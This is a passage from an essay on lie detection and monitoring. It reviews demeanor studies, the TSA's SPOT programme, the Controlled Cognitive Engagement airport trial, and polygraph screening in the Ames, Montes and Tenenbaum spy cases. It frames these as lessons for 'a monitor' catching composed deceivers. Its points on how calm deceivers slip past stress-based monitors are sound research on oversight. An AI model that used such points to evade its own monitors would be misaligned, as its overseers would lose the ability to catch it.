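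These results are evidence against the existence of a small class of people who are transparent whenever they lie. They are easier to reconcile with an explanation based on demeanor, because Volz and colleagues also found that a speaker's lies and truths could differ in how detectable they were. Someone who looks honest is easy to judge correctly when telling the truth and hard when lying, and the two cancel out in that person's average. The calculation above still works if 13% of lies, rather than 13% of liars, are transparent, but each new lie would then give a monitor another chance to catch the same liar.

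### Does distrust make honest people look worse?

Matched and mismatched sets produce inversion through the choice of speakers, but *The Limits of Conscious Deception Detection* (Stel, Schwarz and colleagues, 2020) reported that a judge's state of mind can produce it too. In the study, 93 students watched eight videos of people who denied stealing $100, half of them truthfully. Some students squinted as they watched, which was meant to induce distrust, and the others opened their eyes wide, which was meant to induce trust. In a pilot with 24 people, those who squinted had rated faces as less trustworthy.

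On a seven-point scale of deceitfulness, the squinting students rated truth-tellers 4.15 on average and liars 3.27, while the wide-eyed students rated truth-tellers 3.27 and liars 4.22. The effect size was −0.89 under distrust (squinting) and 1.07 under trust (wide eyes), where a negative value means that truth-tellers seemed more deceitful than liars. In a second study, 54 students each watched one of four silent clips. The squinting students again rated truth-tellers as more deceitful, with an effect size of −2.09, while those with wide eyes or no instructions saw no clear difference.

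Stel and colleagues think this happens because distrust makes people reason consciously about whether someone is lying and then apply false beliefs about cues such as averted eyes. In the second study, the number of false cues students mentioned partly accounted for the effect.

Levine doubts both the finding and the explanation. Judges are usually slightly better than chance and recognise truths better than lies, and Levine writes that findings to the contrary are "refuted by literally hundreds of results". Warning people about possible deception makes them worse at recognising truths and better at recognising lies, and the two effects roughly cancel out. The equivalent in a monitor would be lowering the threshold for flagging. Levine also objects that averted eyes and similar cues are uninformative, not signs of honesty. Judges who rely on them should score near chance, and could score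 far below it only if the speakers were very unusual.

In their *Response*, Stel and van Dijk (2021) answer that the hundreds of results come from studies that did not induce distrust. They distinguish distrust, which means expecting bad motives, from suspicion, which means being unsure about motives. They also point out that one of their false cues does point the wrong way, because people expect liars to move their hands more when liars may move them less. Nearly 28% of their participants mentioned hand movements. They add that false cues explained only part of the effect, so something they did not measure may also have contributed. Levine cites a 2005 training experiment as evidence that teaching people wrong cues does not push accuracy below chance, while Stel and van Dijk cite the same experiment as an example of accuracy below chance.

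The point about hand movements is weak. Even if liars move their hands less by 0.38 standard deviations, the larger of the published estimates, a judge who relied only on hand movements would still be right about 42% of the time. The distinction between distrust and suspicion is more reasonable, but it needs evidence from many more speakers. Suppose half of all people look honest, and judges are right about 80% of matched speakers and 20% of mismatched ones. About one in seven studies with eight randomly chosen speakers would then find accuracy of 35% or lower, but almost no studies with 100 speakers would.

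But unusual speakers can't fully explain the first study, because the trusting and distrusting students watched the same eight videos. If those speakers were mostly mismatched, the trusting students should have done badly too. Levine's theory holds that intuitive judgments follow demeanor while deliberate ones depend more on what people say. This could explain why trusting students did well on matched speakers, but distrusting students should then have scored near chance, not far below it. Neither side has a convincing account of the reversal. With so few speakers, and about nine students in each group of the second study, the results are weak evidence that distrust causes it.

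### Which honest people look dishonest

Many people associate averted eyes and repetitive movements with both autism and lying, so autistic adults are an obvious group to study. Lim, Young and Brewer (2021), in *Autistic Adults May Be Erroneously Perceived as Deceptive and Lacking Credibility*, filmed 30 autistic and 29 non-autistic adults answering questions about an envelope of cash. None had taken the money, and all said so. Online, 713 people each watched one video and rated how deceptive the speaker seemed on a scale from 2 to 12.

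The autistic speakers scored 0.86 points higher on average, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.39 to 1.33. The gap is modest, about 9% of the scale's range, but everyone in the videos was honest, so all of it is error. The experimenters then asked viewers to rate the speaker again on the understanding that the speaker was autistic. The gap shrank to 0.20 and was no longer statistically significant. Viewers of non-autistic speakers received the same instruction, so this doesn't show exactly what accurate disclosure would achieve.

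Contrary to what Lim and colleagues expected, averted eyes did not explain the gap. They were the reason viewers gave most often, but the autistic speakers did not avert their eyes significantly more than the others (35% of the time against 29%), and doing so did not predict suspicion. None of the other behaviours the researchers coded explained the gap either. Yet trainee psychologists who didn't know who was autistic noticed a difference in how the two groups came across overall, which fits Levine's view that people respond to demeanor as a whole. But the groups also differed in other ways, since the non-autistic speakers were all university students and included more women.

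The setting probably matters too. Lim and colleagues contrast their result with a 2019 study by Maras, Crane and colleagues, in which mock jurors found autistic and non-autistic witnesses equally credible. Those witnesses described a first-aid incident and had no obvious reason to lie.

Lack of detail is one of the better-supported cues to lying, but interviewers who listen for it and ignore demeanor may still mistake honest people for liars. Bagnall, Cadman and colleagues (2023), in *Police suspect interviews with autistic adults*, put 32 autistic and 33 non-autistic adults through a virtual burglary, some as innocent participants and some as guilty. In mock police interviews afterwards, innocent autistic suspects gave fewer details that supported their innocence than innocent non-autistic suspects did.

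These comparisons show that some honest people look more dishonest than other honest people, but not that they look more dishonest than liars, which would be inversion. They also suggest which honest people a monitor is more likely to flag by mistake.

Looking nervous doesn't always arouse suspicion, either. Lim and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 studies in which people found rape complainants more credible when they cried than when they smiled or showed little emotion. They also describe a theory that observers are suspicious of behavior that violates their expectations, rather than of fidgeting or averted eyes in themselves. Observers who expect distress may therefore doubt a calm honest person and believe a distressed one. In the scoring model, a would then be negative, and a deceiver would do better to look upset.

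## Airport screening: watching for stress compared with asking questions

Border officers are more likely to hold distress against a traveller. In 1980 the psychologists Kraut and Poe staged a mock customs inspection in which professional US customs inspectors and laypeople chose which airline passengers to search. Canter, Ioannou and colleagues (2015), in *Person Perception Aspects of Judgments of Truthfulness in Public Appeals*, report that the judges mostly picked passengers who were young and lower class, seemed nervous, hesitated before answering, gave short answers, avoided eye contact, shifted their posture or had been on pleasure trips. Nervousness best predicted whom they suspected, and the judges used much the same cues.

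In the scoring model, these judges had a large value of a, the weight a monitor gives to strain. That explains who gets searched, but Canter and colleagues treat the accuracy of the judgment as a separate question. Searching nervous people finds more contraband than searching at random only if smugglers look more nervous than other travellers, and laboratory studies suggest that any such difference is small.

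### How SPOT worked

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs security at US airports, built a national programme on similar signs. It began testing Screening of Passengers by Observation Techniques (SPOT) in October 2003 and introduced it at 42 airports in fiscal year 2007. *Aviation Security* (2013) describes the programme in detail. It is an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal programmes for Congress.

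Two behaviour detection officers watched the queue at a checkpoint and exchanged a few words with passengers. TSA said an officer needed less than 30 seconds to observe an average passenger. The officers had learned 94 signs of things such as stress, fear and deception, and they gave points for behaviour or appearance that was unusual for that checkpoint.

Passengers whose points passed a threshold went to referral screening, along with their travelling companions. The officers patted them down, searched their belongings, checked their documents and made casual conversation to find out why they had behaved as they did. This took 13 minutes on average. The officers called the police if a passenger's points then passed a higher threshold, or if they found something like a forged document. The police could release, question or arrest the passenger.

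Officers kept counting signs of nervousness while they searched passengers in public, which gave passengers good reason to become more nervous. The screening itself could therefore move an innocent passenger closer to a police referral.

By fiscal year 2012 TSA had about 3,000 of these officers at 176 airports and had spent about $900 million on the programme since 2007. GAO analysed two years of records from 49 of the airports. Officers there referred about 61,000 passengers for screening and passed about 8,700 of them (14%) to the police, who arrested 365 (0.6% of the 61,000). If the same share of referred passengers was arrested at the other airports, the programme cost about $800,000 per arrest in those years.

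Even 0.6% probably overstates SPOT's precision at finding attackers. The database listed six reasons for arrest: forged documents, illegal immigration status, outstanding warrants, suspected drugs, undeclared currency and "other". TSA officials said air marshals had forwarded 50 to 60 referrals to other agencies to check for links to terrorism, but that they rarely learned the outcome. The records also cover only passengers whom officers had referred, so they can't be used to count the composed deceivers whom officers missed.

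How often officers referred passengers varied widely by officer and airport. Rates ranged from 0 to 26 referrals per 160 hours of work, and at least 76 of 2,199 officers took part in no referrals over two years. Of 25 officers GAO interviewed, 21 said that colleagues could interpret some of the signs differently. Five said that officers at their airport were choosing passengers by race, national origin or appearance, but GAO did not substantiate this.

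A small 2010 study of a similar programme in another country suggests how selection by appearance can be mistaken for selection by behaviour. Passengers whom officers had picked for their behaviour were more likely than randomly chosen passengers to be sent on for further questioning. The difference disappeared when the researchers compared them with passengers who matched them physically. The researchers concluded that the original result was "more the result of profiling".

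### Was SPOT better than random selection?

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), TSA's parent department, hired a contractor to test the programme. The contractor's study, published in April 2011, covered 43 airports over 11 months. It compared 23,265 passengers whom officers had referred under SPOT with 71,589 whom officers were supposed to have selected at random. It counted passengers as high-risk if they had forged documents or serious prohibited or illegal items, or if the police arrested them. SPOT was between 4 and 52 times more likely than random selection to identify a high-risk passenger, depending on which of these outcomes was used.

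This is the best evidence in SPOT's favour, and if it is right there was no inversion, at least for these offences. GAO raised several objections to it:

- TSA collected the two sets of data at different times. It added 18 airports more than seven months into the study, and 61% of the random selections took place from July to September, compared with 33% of the SPOT referrals. Both the passengers and the number of offenders among them may change with the season.
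- The officers who searched the passengers knew how each had been selected. They may have searched less carefully when they expected to find nothing.
- Passengers chosen at random started with few or no points, while SPOT passengers had already reached the first threshold. Both groups needed the same total before officers called the police, so SPOT passengers were more likely to meet a police officer and to be arrested.
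- Some of the random selection wasn't random. At one airport, officers called out whatever number came to mind and picked the passenger at that place in the queue. At others, local officials excluded types of passenger whom they thought it unreasonable to search.

The reasons for arrest support the third objection. Every arrested passenger from the random group had forged documents or prohibited or illegal items. Most of those arrested after a SPOT referral had neither, and police held them for reasons such as outstanding warrants, public drunkenness and disorderly conduct. Arrests for drunkenness and disorderly conduct are a poor test of whether officers can detect hidden intentions, because those offences are visible.

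By the study's figures, SPOT could have been much better than chance and still have missed more than 99% of the people it was meant to find. About 1.3 billion people passed through the SPOT airports in fiscal years 2011 and 2012, and officers referred roughly one in 15,000. If high-risk passengers were 52 times as likely as others to be referred, officers referred about 52 in every 15,000 of them, or 0.35%. At the lower estimate of four times, they referred 0.03%. Officers could not watch everyone, so these are hit rates for the whole programme, not for an officer looking at a particular passenger.

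### Signs that were more common among low-risk passengers

The contractor also analysed individual behavioural signs, using 247,630 referrals from 2006 to 2010, and reported that 14 of 41 were associated with at least one high-risk outcome. When GAO repeated the analysis with all the referrals together, it found 18 such signs. But it also found that 20 of the 41 were significantly more common among passengers who did not have at least one of the high-risk outcomes. The contractor's report had not mentioned any signs with this opposite pattern.

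Everyone in the data had already been referred, which can make a neutral sign look like a sign of innocence, so the apparent inversion for nearly half of the signs may not be real. Suppose officers refer anyone who sweats or contradicts themselves, and only contradictions are related to smuggling. Most of the referred passengers who sweated will have told a consistent story, because sweating was enough to get them referred. Those who didn't sweat must all have contradicted themselves. Sweating will therefore seem to go with innocence in the records even if smugglers and other travellers sweat equally often.

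The records were also poor. Officers could enter only eight behaviours for each passenger, however many they saw, and GAO considered the data too unreliable to establish which signs worked. The 20 reversed signs are a reason to distrust SPOT's points system, but they don't show that honest passengers generally scored higher than dishonest ones.

### The government's reply, and the end of the programme

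DHS rejected GAO's recommendation to limit funding. It said GAO had introduced errors by using different statistical methods and had ignored unpublished research in favour of studies that "lacked ecological and external validity" for airports. It also objected that GAO had left out research on what people say, although talking to passengers was a large part of the officers' work.

GAO answered that it had first repeated the contractor's analysis with the same methods, then extended it. The studies it relied on, including the meta-analyses of lie detection, covered some high-stakes situations, such as a police interview with an accused murderer. SPOT's procedures placed the interview after the referral, so officers did not use it to decide whom to refer. GAO is right about the order, which matters because even a good interview can't catch a composed deceiver whom nobody has stopped.

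DHS also said that SPOT was meant to find people showing simple emotions such as fear or stress and send them for closer screening, not to identify liars or terrorists specifically. GAO pointed out that TSA's own documents gave the purpose as finding passengers who intended harm. But even on DHS's description, fear or stress is a useful warning only if it is more common among people who intend harm, and many honest passengers are stressed because they are late, afraid of flying or worried about immigration.

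Congress responded in March 2015 by withholding $25 million from TSA's headquarters budget until the agency reported its evidence. TSA cut its list of signs from 94 to 36 and gave GAO 178 sources to support them. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2017) found no valid evidence for 28 of the 36. Of the 178 sources, 137 were items like news articles, opinion pieces, presentations and screenshots of medical websites. Only three were sound original research that applied to the signs TSA had cited them for, and together they supported eight signs. The lack of valid evidence doesn't prove that the other 28 signs are useless, but TSA had been using such signs to decide whom to search for ten years.

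TSA ended SPOT as a separate programme in fiscal year 2017 and abolished the post of behaviour detection officer. It moved about 2,660 screeners and $196 million to ordinary checkpoint work, according to a later note on the recommendation in GAO's *Aviation Security* (2013). TSA officials said GAO's recommendation was one of several factors in the decision to cut the number of officers.

### A trial of questions against suspicious signs

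SPOT's evaluators had no reliable way to know which passengers were deceiving them. British psychologists Thomas Ormerod and Coral Dando solved this by sending their own deceivers through real airports. Their 2015 paper, *Finding a needle in a haystack*, describes a double-blind trial of Controlled Cognitive Engagement (CCE), an interview method they had developed.

Bower's *Right questions could help spot devious air passengers* describes a study of 162 security agents from seven large European airports. Researchers randomly assigned 79 of them to learn CCE, with a week in the classroom and a week of on-the-job training, and all but two passed. The other 83 kept using the standard interview for flights to the United States, in which agents ask every passenger the same questions and look for suspicious signs such as agitation or sweating. Both kinds of interview lasted about three minutes.

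Over eight months, 204 mock passengers joined the queues, about one for every thousand genuine passengers. Dando (2014) explains in *A new way to spot danger at airports* that each received a valid ticket, an itinerary and a false cover story a week beforehand, and arrived dressed for travel with a suitcase. They earned £60 for taking part and another £60 if they got through. The agents did not know which passengers were mock passengers, and a mock passenger counted as caught if an agent sent them for further screening.

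Agents using CCE caught 66% of the mock passengers, while agents looking for suspicious signs caught fewer than 5%. Both groups flagged less than 1% of genuine passengers, about the same as in the six months before the trial, so CCE's higher hit rate did not come from flagging more people. The researchers could not tell whether any of the genuine passengers were lying, but nearly all of them were presumably honest.

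Dando and Ormerod recorded and surveyed 120 genuine passengers at Heathrow during the trial, 60 for each method, and later published the data in *Aviation security by consent using the Controlled Cognitive Engagement (CCE) alternative screening* (2020). The lower four rows of the table are averages from that sample.

| | CCE | Suspicious signs |
|---|---|---|
| Mock passengers flagged | 66% | Under 5% |
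| Genuine passengers flagged | Under 1% | Under 1% |
| Questions the agent asked | 10 | 27 |
| Words the passenger spoke | 203 | 26 |
| Pieces of information the passenger gave | 18 | 1 |
| Enjoyment, from 1 to 5 | 4.5 | 3.1 |

The trial had the same base rate as the earlier example, ten deceivers among 10,000 agents. If both methods flag 0.5% of honest passengers, which is a guess within the reported range, each flags about 50 honest passengers out of 10,000. CCE catches six or seven of the ten deceivers, so its precision is about 12%. The suspicious-signs method catches an average of at most 0.5 deceivers, for a precision of no more than about 1%.

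The suspicious-signs method missed nearly all the deceptive mock passengers, but it still flagged a larger share of them than of genuine passengers. The trial did not record which genuine passengers were nervous, so we can't tell whether the few whom agents flagged were mostly the nervous ones.

### Why the questions are harder for liars

A CCE interview has three steps, according to *Finding a Needle in a Haystack* (2015), the slides from a talk by Ormerod and Dando. The agent begins with friendly conversation to see how the passenger normally behaves. The agent then asks open questions that the passenger couldn't have predicted, which commit the passenger to a particular account. Finally, the agent tests that account with a question that anyone telling the truth should be able to answer. The agent repeats this cycle three times before deciding whether to clear the passenger.

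Bower gives the example of a passenger who claims to have studied at Oxford. The agent might ask how to get from the railway station to the university by public transport. A real graduate remembers or can at least say something relevant. Someone with only a cover story realises that a real graduate would know, and has to invent an answer, keep it consistent with everything said so far and guess whether the agent knows the city. After a few such questions, liars tend to give shorter, less informative answers, and agents flag passengers who become evasive.

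The usual interview gives an agent far less information because most of its questions need only one-word answers. Dando and Ormerod saw frequent flyers answer them before the agent had finished asking. Dando told the University of Wolverhampton that looking for suspicious signs "closes down" conversation, which she considers one of the most important behaviours for understanding a threat.

A nervous honest passenger should do better under CCE because fear doesn't make them forget what the screening agent asks about. For example, a graduate whose hands are shaking can still describe the bus from the station. In the scoring model, the questions raise b, the part of the score that comes from deceit itself, so strain has less effect on the result.

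Strain can still affect the score, however. The agent watches for a change in behaviour when the questions become harder, and an honest person may become flustered at that moment. Short and vague answers can come from fear, shyness or poor English, and Bagnall and colleagues' mock police interviews suggest that autistic passengers may be at a disadvantage too. Levine, who studies demeanor, told Inside Science (*New Airport Screening Method Catches More Than 20 Times As Many Liars*, 2014) that he doubted the interviews were as simple for honest passengers as the researchers believed. He still thought airports should adopt CCE at once and keep tracking its results, since it would do no harm as long as it did not increase the number of honest people flagged.

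The Heathrow survey is mildly reassuring. Passengers enjoyed CCE more than the usual interview and found it no less acceptable, although one objected to questions about their history and another wasn't sure the conversation had been a security check. But 115 of the 120 had flown to the United States before, so few people in the sample were new to the experience. The published questions also covered only enjoyment and acceptance, not fear. Dando told Inside Science that passengers found CCE no more stressful than the older method.

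### How far to trust the result

A hit rate of 66% with a false-positive rate of 0.5% is far better than research on lying usually finds. If the scores of liars and honest passengers follow normal curves of equal width, these rates correspond to an effect size of about 3, compared with 0.27 for nervous appearance in the laboratory. Levine called the results "jaw-dropping" if taken at face value. CCE may do so well partly because it gives liars a task they are likely to fail, rather than waiting for them to give themselves away. But one trial isn't enough to confirm an effect this large.

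The trial's main weakness is that the mock passengers risked losing £60 and knew that nobody would arrest them. The psychologist Mark Frank told Bower that the trial therefore can't show whether agents missed nonverbal signs of deception or whether there were none to see. The trial fairly tests how the two methods handle composed deceivers, and the suspicious-signs method did very badly. It is a less fair test of how that method handles frightened smugglers or attackers, who might show more strain.

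Real attackers might also prepare more thoroughly than paid volunteers with a week to practise. Some volunteers went through security several times, and agents using CCE caught them repeatedly, which suggests that a little experience of the interview does not help much. This is weaker evidence about people with months to prepare and much more at stake.

Some of CCE's gain could also have come from fresh attention rather than the questions, because its agents had just completed two weeks of training while their colleagues followed a routine they had used for years. The trial compared CCE with a scripted interview at check-in, whereas SPOT officers watched a queue and chose whom to stop, so the result is stronger evidence against the idea behind SPOT than against SPOT itself.

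Ormerod and Dando have an interest in the method's success. According to their slides, they market products through a company called Controlled Cognitive Engagement Ltd, and the UK Ministry of Defence, the European Union and DHS funded the work. University of Westminster's *Making airports safer and kinder* describes training that Dando later gave to Emirates staff at Dubai airport, Romanian air marshals and US interrogators. The method therefore needs outside confirmation, though the study used random assignment and the agents did not know who the mock passengers were, which makes it harder for the developers' hopes to affect the result.

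Published accounts of the trial also disagree about details. Dando mentions 97 trained officers, while Bower mentions 79, and the University of Westminster gives a hit rate of 72%. Bower dates the interviews to 2013, but the slides report detection rates for January and June 2012. In those slides, CCE caught 63% and then 74% of mock passengers, while the older method caught 3% and then none. Other accounts give the older method 3% or 5%. These discrepancies make the main finding harder to check, but they don't undermine it, because CCE catches more than ten times as many deceivers as the older method in every version.

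No independent team appears to have repeated the trial. In *Non-coercive human intelligence gathering*, Dando and Ormerod, who also ran the trial, tested an adapted form of CCE on a different task. They gave people a reason to withhold information about someone involved in a staged argument, and the adapted CCE drew out more information than another interview technique did. A University of Portsmouth team, whose work PsyPost reported, also used a verbal method in an airport setting, but it was a different one, the Verifiability Approach.

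By May 2015, according to Ormerod and Dando, agents had used CCE to screen more than three million passengers. Outside the trial, nobody knew how many passengers were deceivers, so these screenings can't confirm the hit rate.

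## Polygraph screening for spies

A polygraph records a person's breathing, sweating and heart activity while an examiner asks yes-or-no questions, so the examiner can measure the stress that airport officers had to judge by eye. Several US agencies use it to test people who handle secrets, some before hiring them and many again every few years. No bodily reaction is specific to lying, so the examiner infers deceit from reactions that are unusually strong for that person. This makes the polygraph an anomaly-based monitor.

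### How examiners score a test

The usual method uses two kinds of question. Relevant questions concern the matter under investigation, such as whether the person has ever given secrets to a foreign government. Comparison questions concern vaguer failings that make almost anyone uneasy, such as whether the person has ever lied to someone who trusted them. For each bodily measure, the examiner scores the difference between the reaction to each relevant question and the reaction to a nearby comparison question, then adds up the scores. Stronger reactions to the relevant questions count as a sign of deceit, stronger reactions to the comparison questions count as a sign of honesty, and roughly equal reactions make the result inconclusive.

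The method handles general nervousness better than an officer watching a queue can. Someone who is tense throughout the test reacts more to both kinds of question, so much of the tension cancels out. But the fear of being disbelieved about spying doesn't cancel out, because it is strongest at the questions about spying. A loyal employee who knows that a failed test could end a career has good reason to fear those questions more than one about an old lie. Treating that fear as a sign of deception is Ekman's Othello error. A spy who isn't especially afraid of the questions about spying may pass.

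### What the research supports

The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) reviewed the scientific evidence on polygraphs for the US government, mainly to judge whether they were suitable for screening employees. It used 57 studies to estimate accuracy. Most of the relevant research fell below the standard that US science agencies usually require for funding.

In the laboratory studies, people lied about mock crimes and had little to lose. In the field studies, researchers often had no independent way to know who had lied, and some examiners already knew the evidence against the suspect. Some field studies also included cases whose outcome the test had influenced. For example, a guilty suspect who fails may confess under further questioning, which confirms the result. If a guilty suspect passes, the questioning may stop and the mistake may never be discovered.

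The Council still concluded that tests about a specific incident can tell lies from truth "well above chance, though well below perfection", at least among people untrained in beating them. It thought real accuracy was almost certainly lower than the studies suggested. Liars generally reacted more than truth-tellers, which is evidence against inversion in these tests, but that result is for whole groups, not for composed liars and frightened truth-tellers. The Council also cites evidence that truthful people may react as liars are expected to if they belong to a stigmatised group or if others believe they are guilty.

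Polygraph examiners argue that mock-crime studies understate the test's accuracy because real suspects care more about the result. Ekman makes a similar argument about lies in general. The National Research Council found neither a compelling theoretical reason nor clear evidence for the examiners' claim.

Screening is harder than investigating a specific incident. A suspect knows whether they took a particular file home yesterday, but an employee may be unsure whether a careless remark years ago counts as revealing secrets, and could feel deceptive while answering truthfully. The Council found no agency with clear and stable criteria for judging answers to screening questions. Only four of the 57 studies simulated screening, and even those were about specific incidents. The one field study of actual screening was flawed, but its results were consistent with the expectation that screening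 would be less accurate than investigating specific incidents.

### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

The Council illustrated this with a hypothetical agency of 10,000 employees, ten of them spies. It assumed an AUROC of 0.90, which is higher than it thought the polygraph could achieve in practice. The first two rows of the table give the Council's figures, and the other rows follow from them.

| | Sensitive threshold | Strict threshold |
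|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail | 8 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Loyal employees who fail | 1,598 of 9,990 | 39 of 9,990 |
| Precision | 0.5% | 4.9% |
| Chance that someone who passes is a spy | 0.02% | 0.08% |

At the sensitive threshold, about 200 loyal employees fail for every spy who fails. The strict threshold passes nearly all the loyal employees and also eight of the ten spies. It classifies more than 99.5% of employees correctly, but passing everyone without a test would be correct for about 99.9%.

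A pass on the strict test is also weak evidence of loyalty, since it lowers the chance that an employee is a spy only from 0.10% to 0.08%. A pass on the sensitive test lowers that chance to about a quarter of the original 0.10%, but an agency can make passes that informative only by failing about one loyal employee in six.

The polygraph's precision is low in these examples, but spies are still more likely to fail than loyal employees. A failed test multiplies the odds that someone is a spy by about five at the sensitive threshold and about 51 at the strict one. With a less accurate polygraph, one with an AUROC of 0.80 and normally distributed scores of equal variance for both groups, catching eight spies would mean failing about 3,600 loyal employees. If the agency limited false alarms to about 40, that polygraph would catch fewer than one spy on average. The Council concluded that the polygraph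 was not accurate enough for federal agencies to rely on it for screening employees.

### Aldrich Ames

Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who worked on Soviet operations, began selling secrets to the KGB in April 1985. The CIA eventually lost nearly all its active agents in the Soviet Union. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *An Assessment of the Aldrich H. Ames Espionage Case* (1994) describes the routine polygraph test he took on 2 May 1986. Ames recalled being "very anxious and tremendously worried" when he heard about it.

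Ames reacted repeatedly when the polygraph examiner asked whether a foreign intelligence service had tried to recruit him. He said he was sensitive about the subject because his work involved recruiting Soviet officials. He added that a recent defector might have told the Soviets about him, and that they might approach him in Rome, his next post. The examiner concluded that talking had relieved Ames's worries, repeated the questions and judged him truthful. The examiner described Ames as "bright [and] direct", and the examiner's supervisors agreed with the result.

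The FBI reread the charts in June 1993. It found that the CIA had never resolved Ames's reaction to the recruitment question, and it saw significant signs of deception when the examiner asked about disclosing secrets. The FBI was already investigating Ames, so hindsight may have made the signs look clearer, but the original examiner had also noticed his reaction to the recruitment question. Ames was therefore a strained deceiver, at least on that question, and the test failed mainly because a person accepted his explanation.

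Ames passed the polygraph again in 1991. A draft report by the CIA's inspector general criticised the agency for passing him both times despite signs that he had lied about his finances, according to a Washington Post account relayed in Deseret News' *Warnings on Ames ignored, report says*.

Ames had paid cash for a $540,000 house on a salary of less than $70,000 and let colleagues believe his wife's family was rich. The CIA and FBI began a full investigation only in 1993. According to WETA's *DC's Spy Mailboxes* (2024), agents searched his rubbish, tapped his phone and followed his car from a light aircraft. They also recovered messages to the KGB from his home computer and traced large bank deposits. The FBI arrested him in February 1994.

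While Ames was in Rome, the CIA investigated another officer from his old division, who generally had trouble with routine polygraph tests and was spending far more than a CIA salary. The money turned out to come from a spouse's inheritance, the kind of explanation that Ames gave falsely. The investigation lasted a year and diverted the only investigator assigned to find out who had betrayed the Soviet agents. The CIA also removed the officer from sensitive operations. The polygraph was only partly to blame, because a colleague's tip about the spending had prompted the inquiry.

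### Ana Montes

Ana Montes was already spying for Cuba when she joined the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) in 1985. She became one of its leading experts on Cuba. In March 1994 she took a polygraph test and passed "seemingly with flying colors", according to the retired DIA investigator Scott Carmichael. He is quoted in *Ignoring Science After Cuban Spy Ana Belen Montes Beat the Polygraph*, an article on a website that campaigns against polygraph testing.

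The public version of the official inquiry, the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Actions Taken to Deter, Detect and Investigate the Espionage* (2005), blacks out most of the account of Montes's polygraph test. The DIA had not kept the charts, so nobody could reexamine them as the FBI had done with Ames's. The public record therefore doesn't show whether Montes stayed calm or an examiner dismissed her reactions.

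One colleague did become suspicious. In February 1996, after Cuba shot down two civilian aircraft, Montes was helping at the Pentagon and reportedly left early, visibly agitated, after a phone call. The colleague reported her to the DIA that April, partly because of her political views and her role in arranging a meeting just before the shootdown. When a DIA investigator interviewed her in November, she relaxed once she realised what the interview was about. She gave satisfactory answers, and the investigator could not substantiate the allegations.

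Yet a supervisor noticed that Montes became nervous at office birthday parties, where she fidgeted and left as soon as she could. A monitor looking for nervousness would have found more signs of it at a party than in the security interview.

The FBI later searched for an unidentified Cuban agent, using clues that included travel to the US naval base at Guantánamo Bay. The search eventually led to Montes. After months of surveillance, agents arrested her in September 2001 and told her they had information from a senior Cuban intelligence official. Spyscape's *Ana Montes* also credits tips from suspicious colleagues. Their suspicions may have helped, but investigators needed outside information to act on them.

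### A loyal engineer who failed

David Tenenbaum, an engineer who designed armour for the US Army, spoke Hebrew and often worked with Israeli officials. The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Case of Mr. David Tenenbaum* (2008) describes how colleagues began reporting him as a possible Israeli spy in 1992. Some of them later withdrew or softened their allegations.

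In February 1997 Tenenbaum agreed to a polygraph test, which he believed was for a routine security clearance. When he arrived, he saw the word "espionage" on a form and, he later testified, became extremely nervous. The examiner had already read the investigators' file on him. After about six and a half hours, the examiner concluded that Tenenbaum had been deceptive about disclosing secrets and reported that he had admitted doing so inadvertently. Tenenbaum denied admitting this. Nobody had recorded or observed the session, and the examiner later destroyed the handwritten notes.

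The Army suspended Tenenbaum's access to secrets and put him on paid leave. The FBI searched his home and watched his family around the clock. Prosecutors declined to bring charges in 1998 because the evidence was insufficient, but the Army revoked his clearance in 2000. It restored the clearance in 2003 and raised it to top secret. The inspector general found the allegations unsubstantiated and concluded that he would probably have been treated differently if he had not been Jewish.

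Officials already suspected Tenenbaum, and the test gave them grounds to act. He fits the Council's description of a truthful person whom others already believe guilty, although the inquiry did not establish that fear caused his result. The FBI's lead agent interviewed him the next day and was surprised by his answers, gestures and facial expressions, which raised doubts about the examiner's report. The search still went ahead, although the agent later testified to having believed Tenenbaum.

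### What a few famous cases can show

These cases show that spies can pass and that honest employees can suffer serious harm after failing, but not how often either happens. Ames and Montes are famous because they passed and then did enormous damage, whereas a spy caught by a pre-employment polygraph would have done too little to become famous. People who never applied because they feared the test leave no record. Some spies may also have passed and never been found.

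The same applies to honest people who fail. Tenenbaum's case became public because the papers for the FBI's search warrant were not sealed, and the details came out because he sued and a senator later requested an inquiry. An applicant who loses a job offer after a false result may never be able to prove it was false.

### Deterrence and admissions

Intelligence agencies defend the polygraph partly by pointing to people it has exposed. The CIA's *SECOM Report on Polygraph*, which the National Security Agency wanted to use in testimony at Senate hearings planned for February 1984, cites foreign services' attempts to infiltrate US intelligence. It also cites people who passed ordinary background checks before a polygraph test revealed misconduct. In 1994 a government commission called the test a significant deterrent. The CIA's medical office told the commission that full polygraph examinations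 let it screen out 50% to 75% of its most troubled applicants. Many applicants disqualify themselves by admitting something during the interview, which saves the agency the cost of a background investigation.

Some spies' behaviour also supports the deterrence argument. The inquiry into Montes cites four other spies who would not have applied for jobs that required a polygraph test, because they feared it would expose them. Ames said after his arrest that he might not have started spying if he had known he would face a test the following year, but he kept spying after that test. When Montes applied to the DIA, she knew that it did not test applicants, so the polygraph may have pushed some spies towards agencies that did not use it rather than stopping them.

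The National Research Council accepted that polygraph screening probably has some value in deterring spies and drawing out admissions, but pointed out that this value comes from people's belief that the test works. In principle, a machine that recorded nothing could do both equally well if everyone believed in it. Counting admissions therefore doesn't show that the polygraph detects lies, or even how much it adds to a long interview, unless someone compares interviews with and without it. An unrecorded confession can also be hard to verify, as with Tenenbaum's disputed admission.

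The Council also warned that overconfidence in the polygraph could lead agencies to relax other security measures and lose skilled staff to false results. It advised that, if agencies used the test at all, a failed result should only trigger a detailed investigation, not decide someone's employment. Medical screening often works this way, but doctors usually have a more accurate second test, which polygraph screening lacks.

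The agencies kept using polygraph screening. After the Montes case, the inspector general recommended polygraph testing for all applicants for DIA jobs with access to top-secret material, and the agency's director agreed in principle. A later internal DIA record cites both 2015 rules for using polygraphs in security vetting and training material for the Test for Espionage and Sabotage. The Council had examined a validation study of that test. The test's accuracy was similar to that of other laboratory tests, but the people who lied in the study did so about a specific, recent incident, so the study is weak evidence that the test works for questions about a whole career.

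## Employees told to steal documents: the MITRE experiments

A spy calm enough to pass a polygraph test still has to find, open and copy secret documents, and office computers record these actions. If the actions stand out from ordinary work, a monitor could catch a composed deceiver without detecting any nervousness. Researchers at MITRE, a non-profit that works mainly for the US government, have tested this by asking employees to steal information from real company networks.

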